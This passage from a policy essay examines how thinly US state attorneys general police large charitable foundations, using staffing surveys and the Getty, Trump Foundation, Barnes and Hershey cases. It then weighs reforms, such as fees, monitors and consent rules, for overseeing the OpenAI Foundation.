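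The IRS could put even more financial pressure on the Foundation than it did on the Bishop Estate. Suppose the Foundation lost its exemption and sold $25 billion of shares to pay for its health and AI resilience pledge. If nearly the whole price counted as profit, federal corporate tax would take about

21% × $25 billion = $5.25 billion.

The IRS enforces tax law, not a charity's particular mission. It had grounds to threaten the Bishop Estate because the trustees appeared to be enriching themselves. If the Foundation's directors neglected safety without enriching anyone, the IRS might have no reason to intervene, and the attorneys general would have to enforce the mission.

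## How often attorneys general police large foundations

There is no national count of how often American attorneys general act against large foundations. Researchers have instead counted the people available to do the work, and most states have very few. In the best-known cases, attorneys general stepped in after newspapers exposed a problem or trustees announced a plan.

### About 355 people for a million charities

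*State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016) was the first systematic study of state charity offices. Lott, Boris and colleagues reviewed the laws of 56 states and territories, surveyed 61 offices in 2013 and 2014 with a 92% response rate, and interviewed officials at 39. One author worked for New York's attorney general and another had retired from the California attorney general's office, so the study partly reflects the enforcers' view.

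By one count, about 355 staff, including accountants, investigators and support workers, oversaw about a million charities, or roughly 2,800 per employee. An employee who spent 1,800 hours a year solely on oversight could give each charity 38 minutes a year.

| Full-time staff, or the equivalent | Number of jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 15 |
| 1 to 2.9 | 10 |
| 3 to 4.9 | 7 |
| 5 to 9.9 | 7 |
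| 10 or more | 9 |

Even if each of the 39 smaller jurisdictions had the most staff its row allows, together they would have had only

(15 × 1) + (10 × 2.9) + (7 × 4.9) + (7 × 9.9) ≈ 148.

The nine largest must therefore have had more than 200 of the 355, an average of at least about 23 each. California is probably one of the nine, but the offices answered anonymously, so the survey has no separate figure for California or Delaware.

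Much of attorneys general's charity enforcement has little to do with large foundations. Of the officials interviewed, 62% named fundraising abuse as one of their most common areas of enforcement, while 36% named governance and the same share named the enforcement of trusts. A foundation funded by the shares it holds has no donors to mislead, so an office that relies on donors' complaints may never hear about it.

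Offices with more staff may not bring more lawsuits. Adelstein and Boris, in *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*, reanalyzed the survey and found that states with two oversight offices tended to have more staff per charity and to report more ways of enforcing registration rules. But Lott and colleagues had found no statistical link between an office's size and most of the actions it took against other violations. The exceptions were bringing criminal cases and seeking repayment for a charity, which larger offices were more likely to do. Lott later led work on an index that scores more than 40 features of each state's rules, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, but it doesn't measure how often officials use them.

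The headcount is more than ten years old. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) write in *Charitable Oversight* that state resources have stayed largely static, while the Internal Revenue Service granted tax exemption to more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023. The average workload has therefore probably grown.

The average exaggerates the problem for large foundations, though, because there are so few of them. One lawyer could read the yearly filings of a state's ten richest charities. The attorney general's office is strained when one of those charities fights an investigation, as the Bishop Estate's trustees did with the estate's money.

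### The Getty Trust: a monitor and no penalty

In July 2005 California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, began investigating the J. Paul Getty Trust, an arts foundation in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times had reported that the trust's chief executive, Barry Munitz, was living lavishly at its expense. Munitz regularly sent his driver to Long Beach to pick up tapes of his favorite television shows, according to the newspaper's *State Ends Inquiry, Names Monitor for Getty Trust*.

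Lockyer published his findings in October 2006. Munitz had broken the law by using staff for personal errands, and the trustees had improperly paid for his wife's travel and spent more than $21,500 on art for retiring trustees. But the investigators found no fraud, accepted Munitz's pay as reasonable, and concluded that the trust had sold land to the developer Eli Broad, a close friend of Munitz, at a fair price.

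By then Munitz had resigned, repaid $250,000 and given up more than $2 million in benefits. Because these sums exceeded the trust's losses, Lockyer decided not to sue. Instead, he appointed a former attorney general, John Van de Kamp, to monitor the trust for two fiscal years. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Issues Report Criticizing Getty Trustees, Former President Munitz* (2006) describes this as the first time the office had imposed a monitor in a charitable trust case. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the trust had to pay the monitor's costs.

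Lockyer had called Munitz a close friend. The Los Angeles Times' *Lockyer Admits to Lunch With Getty's Ex-Chief* reported that the two had lunch in January 2006, during the investigation, and that Munitz told Lockyer he planned to quit. Lockyer's spokesman denied that the office had gone easy on anyone, and its report did find that Munitz broke the law. But Lockyer could have avoided the suspicion by handing the case to someone else.

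Senator Charles Grassley, then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, blamed the law for the mild result. He said the law was too limited or unclear for Lockyer to act on executive pay or the trust's business dealings with its own trustees.

### The Trump Foundation: closure and $2 million

New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation in June 2018, during Trump's first term. The suit followed a two-year investigation, according to Common Dreams (2019), and the law firm Porter Simon traces the case to stories in The Washington Post. The state alleged that the foundation had spent $10,000 on a portrait of Trump and more than $100,000 to settle legal claims against his Mar-a-Lago resort and a golf club, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The People of the State of New York v. Trump*.

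That December, the foundation agreed to dissolve, and it later agreed to divide its remaining $1.78 million among eight charities. Three of Trump's children took a course on the duties of charity directors. Trump admitted that his campaign had organized a fundraiser for veterans in January 2016 and had decided which groups got the money.

Judge Saliann Scarpulla only had to decide how much Trump owed for the fundraiser. The attorney general sought the full $2.823 million the fundraiser had brought into the foundation, plus a penalty of twice the damages. Scarpulla awarded $2 million instead because the money had eventually reached veterans' charities. She refused the penalty because Trump had accepted conditions on any future role in a New York charity, including a board with an independent majority. FindLaw publishes the decision as *The People of the State of New York v. Donald Trump*.

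The Associated Press (2019) reported that Trump called the case "politically motivated harassment". His own admissions show there was something to investigate, but they leave open whether an attorney general from his own party would have investigated as thoroughly.

### Two Pennsylvania cases, one passive and one forceful

Albert Barnes left a collection of Cézannes, Renoirs and Matisses in the Philadelphia suburb of Merion, with instructions that it stay there. In 2002 the Barnes Foundation's trustees asked a court to let them move it to the city. The attorney general's office supported them before the hearings began.

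In January 2004 Judge Stanley Ott wrote that only the attorney general could have demanded information about alternatives to the move, but that the office "merely sat as second chair" to the foundation's lawyers. He called this an "abdication of that office's responsibility" (quoted in ArtsJournal, 2010).

The office's support for the move left nobody with full authority to oppose it. According to an opinion piece in Broad Street Review, students at the foundation wanted to oppose the move, but the court had denied them full standing because the attorney general already represented the trust.

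The office had taken some action. At its request, Judge Ott released an audit of the foundation's management in the 1990s, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Barnes Audit Details Management Troubles* (2003). Ott also did some of the oversight that the office had not done. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he held weeks of hearings and demanded detailed plans and projections.

Ott approved the move in December 2004. Opponents later asked him to reconsider, arguing that Mike Fisher, the attorney general when the case began, had failed to protect Barnes's will. Ott refused in 2011, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011). By then the state was reportedly paying about a quarter of the project's $200 million cost.

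Fisher had acted much more forcefully in the summer of 2002, while he was running for governor. The trust that funds the Milton Hershey School for needy children planned to sell its controlling stake in the Hershey chocolate company to diversify. Fisher argued that a sale would hurt workers and the town, and a judge temporarily barred any agreement to sell. Colins (2002) upheld that order on appeal in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The trustees abandoned a $12.5 billion offer from the gum maker Wrigley, according to Reuters (2016).

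### Comparing the four cases

| Charity | Size | What prompted the case | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Trust | $5.5 billion or $10 billion, depending on the news report | Newspaper articles | 15 months | A monitor for two years, no penalty |
| Trump Foundation | $1.8 million at the end | Newspaper articles | More than three years | Dissolution and a $2 million payment |
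| Barnes Foundation | A multibillion-dollar art collection | The trustees' own petition | About 27 months | Court approval of the move |
| Hershey trust | $5.5 billion | The trustees' plan to sell | About five weeks to the appeal ruling | No sale |

Fisher was fast because he only had to block a sale temporarily, which a judge can order on limited evidence if the harm would be hard to undo. The California and New York investigations of past misconduct took much longer because officials had to reconstruct years of spending.

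The smallest charity by far received the harshest remedy. Politics may be part of the reason, but closing the Getty Trust would have punished the public for what the trust's managers did. Closing the OpenAI Foundation would also punish the public for its managers' behavior.

None of the four cases in the table is known to have started with an official reading a charity's routine filings. But these cases are famous partly because newspapers covered them. If an auditor noticed an improper loan and ended it with a letter, the case would not appear in the table.

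### Is enforcement thin?

Atkins and colleagues, who are mostly state charity officials, say that attorney general offices try to correct problems before going to court. An office may write to ask about a problem, send a warning or negotiate a settlement, and sue if these steps don't work. Keeping these efforts private protects honest charities from publicity that could drive away donors.

New York's Charities Bureau searched tax filings for charities that had made loans to their officers or directors, which the state prohibits. It sent these charities violation notices instead of suing, and they had to recover the money and adopt policies against future loans.

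Quiet action can also protect very large assets. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, creditors wanted the city to sell the Detroit Institute of Arts' collection, worth around $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued a formal opinion that the art was held in a charitable trust. The bankruptcy judge concluded that this position would almost certainly win in court and approved a plan that kept the collection together.

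Critics reply that a few successes don't show how often officials act. In the 2016 survey, 98% of offices said they wrote to charities about violations and 85% said they sought informal resolutions. These are the shares of offices that use each method at all, so an office that settles one case a decade counts the same as one that settles a case a week. Lott and colleagues did not ask how often offices acted, and only 49% of the offices that answered said they tracked enforcement actions in their own state.

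The National Association of State Charities Officials (NASCO) publishes summaries of enforcement, such as its *Annual Report on State Enforcement and Regulation* (2024). But NASCO describes the cases in its annual reports as a sample, so they can't show how many violations officials pursued or ignored.

Officials also say that the fear of enforcement keeps charities honest, which is even harder to check. Repayment alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose a director takes $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being found out. If the only consequence is repaying the money, the director comes out $80,000 ahead on average. Discovery would have to cost the director $500,000, including repayment, to remove the expected gain. Munitz lost far more than he repaid, including a job that paid $1.5 million a year, but mainly because newspapers exposed him.

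The two official arguments also conflict. A private settlement spares the charity embarrassment, but directors of other charities never hear about it, so it doesn't deter them. Atkins and colleagues themselves say a large lawsuit may deter others when it is publicized. In discussing fundraising, they also say that informal methods work best when few people are affected, nobody intended fraud and the charity agrees to correct the problem. A dispute over billions of dollars often won't meet those conditions.

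Klick and Sitkoff argue in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2007) that the typical attorney general is an elected politician who gains little from supervising charities. That could explain why officials act late. When New York sued the Trump Foundation, it alleged that the foundation had been breaking the law for more than a decade.

When votes are at stake, an attorney general may protect people other than a trust's beneficiaries. Fisher protected Hershey's neighbors and workers, who could vote for him, but the trust existed for the school's children. Klick and Sitkoff estimate from movements in Hershey's share price that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million, or roughly $67,000 for each resident of the town of Hershey.

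The trial judge, Warren Morgan, gave a partial answer when he noted that the trust already had more income than the school could use. In an earlier case, the trust had reported a surplus of $750 million. The children were therefore unlikely to go without anything soon, but they still depended heavily on one company, which made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments in 2016.

Dante Pellegrini, one of the appeal judges, argued in dissent that Fisher had gone too far, because an attorney general may challenge a sale that violates a trust's terms but has no right to join the trustees in deciding whether to sell. Fisher's concern for the local economy would also fail the test in California's *Holt* decision.

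Two attorneys general won changes to OpenAI's restructuring, and California later sued, which partly answers Brakman Reiser's doubt that attorneys general would take on OpenAI's leaders. So attorneys general will confront a very rich charity when the case has national attention. The staffing figures give much less reason to expect steady supervision once that attention fades. Nobody knows how much serious wrongdoing occurs at large foundations, so the share that goes unpunished is also unknown.

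### Proposals for repair

Officials mostly ask for more money for oversight, as does Tierney Blog's *More Resources Needed for State Charities Oversight* (2016). Legislatures have shown little interest even in reforms that cost less. In 2011 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for states to adopt, finished a model act setting out the powers of attorneys general over charitable assets. Five years later only Maryland had adopted the act, and Hawaii had adopted one section.

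Large charities could pay for their own supervision. A yearly fee of 0.01% on the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion of interests in OpenAI would raise

0.01% × $167 billion = $16.7 million.

At $300,000 per employee, including overhead, that would pay for about 55 people. Unlike the Foundation's existing duty to reimburse California's experts, a fee could cover routine checks. But the fee would come out of charitable funds, and an office that got much of its budget from one foundation might hesitate to upset it. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting the rate in law and pooling the fees from all large charities.

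Relator suits, which private people bring in the attorney general's name, could add outside money and lawyers without creating a new agency. But these suits need the attorney general's permission, so they would not have helped the Barnes students.

Klick and Sitkoff counted almost half the states as letting donors sue by 2007, but many large foundations outlive their founders, as Barnes's did after he died in 1951. In a case like his, a judge could appoint an independent lawyer to argue against any major change that the attorney general supports. This would be cheap, and the court would hear both sides.

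A permanent monitor would learn about problems earlier than an official who waits for a news story. Van de Kamp's job at the Getty was temporary and limited to reviewing three progress reports and advising the state on whether the trustees were following their new rules. A monitor at the OpenAI Foundation would need technical staff to judge whether the safety committee was doing its job, and would still depend on the attorney general to act on any warning. California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI doesn't provide for a monitor, but the state could ask for one if it settles its current lawsuit.

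The Charity Commission, the government regulator for England and Wales, can suspend or remove trustees and appoint temporary managers itself, subject to appeal. American attorneys general generally have to ask a judge for such orders. The commission also publishes reports on its inquiries, so outsiders can check at least part of its work.

But a commission can also be a weak regulator. In 2013 Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the Charity Commission was not regulating charities effectively. A government minister appoints the commission's chair, so it isn't completely independent of politics either. California and Delaware have no equivalent, and creating one would require legislation.

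California could instead require the attorney general's consent before any very large charity gives up control of a business, as it already does for nonprofit health facilities. In 2025, legislators dropped a related idea, the limits on conversions in Assembly Bill 501. A consent rule would put the burden on the charity to justify its plan, but it would not address slow neglect, such as a safety committee that rarely meets, because there would be no transaction to approve.

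Two smaller changes would need no new agency. Atkins and colleagues note that states often file settlements with a court, which can then enforce them. California and Delaware could do the same with any future agreement with OpenAI. Attorneys general could also publish yearly totals of complaints, investigations and settlements involving charities worth more than $1 billion, without naming those they cleared. Outsiders could then test the claim that most enforcement happens out of public view, though many offices would first have to start tracking these figures.
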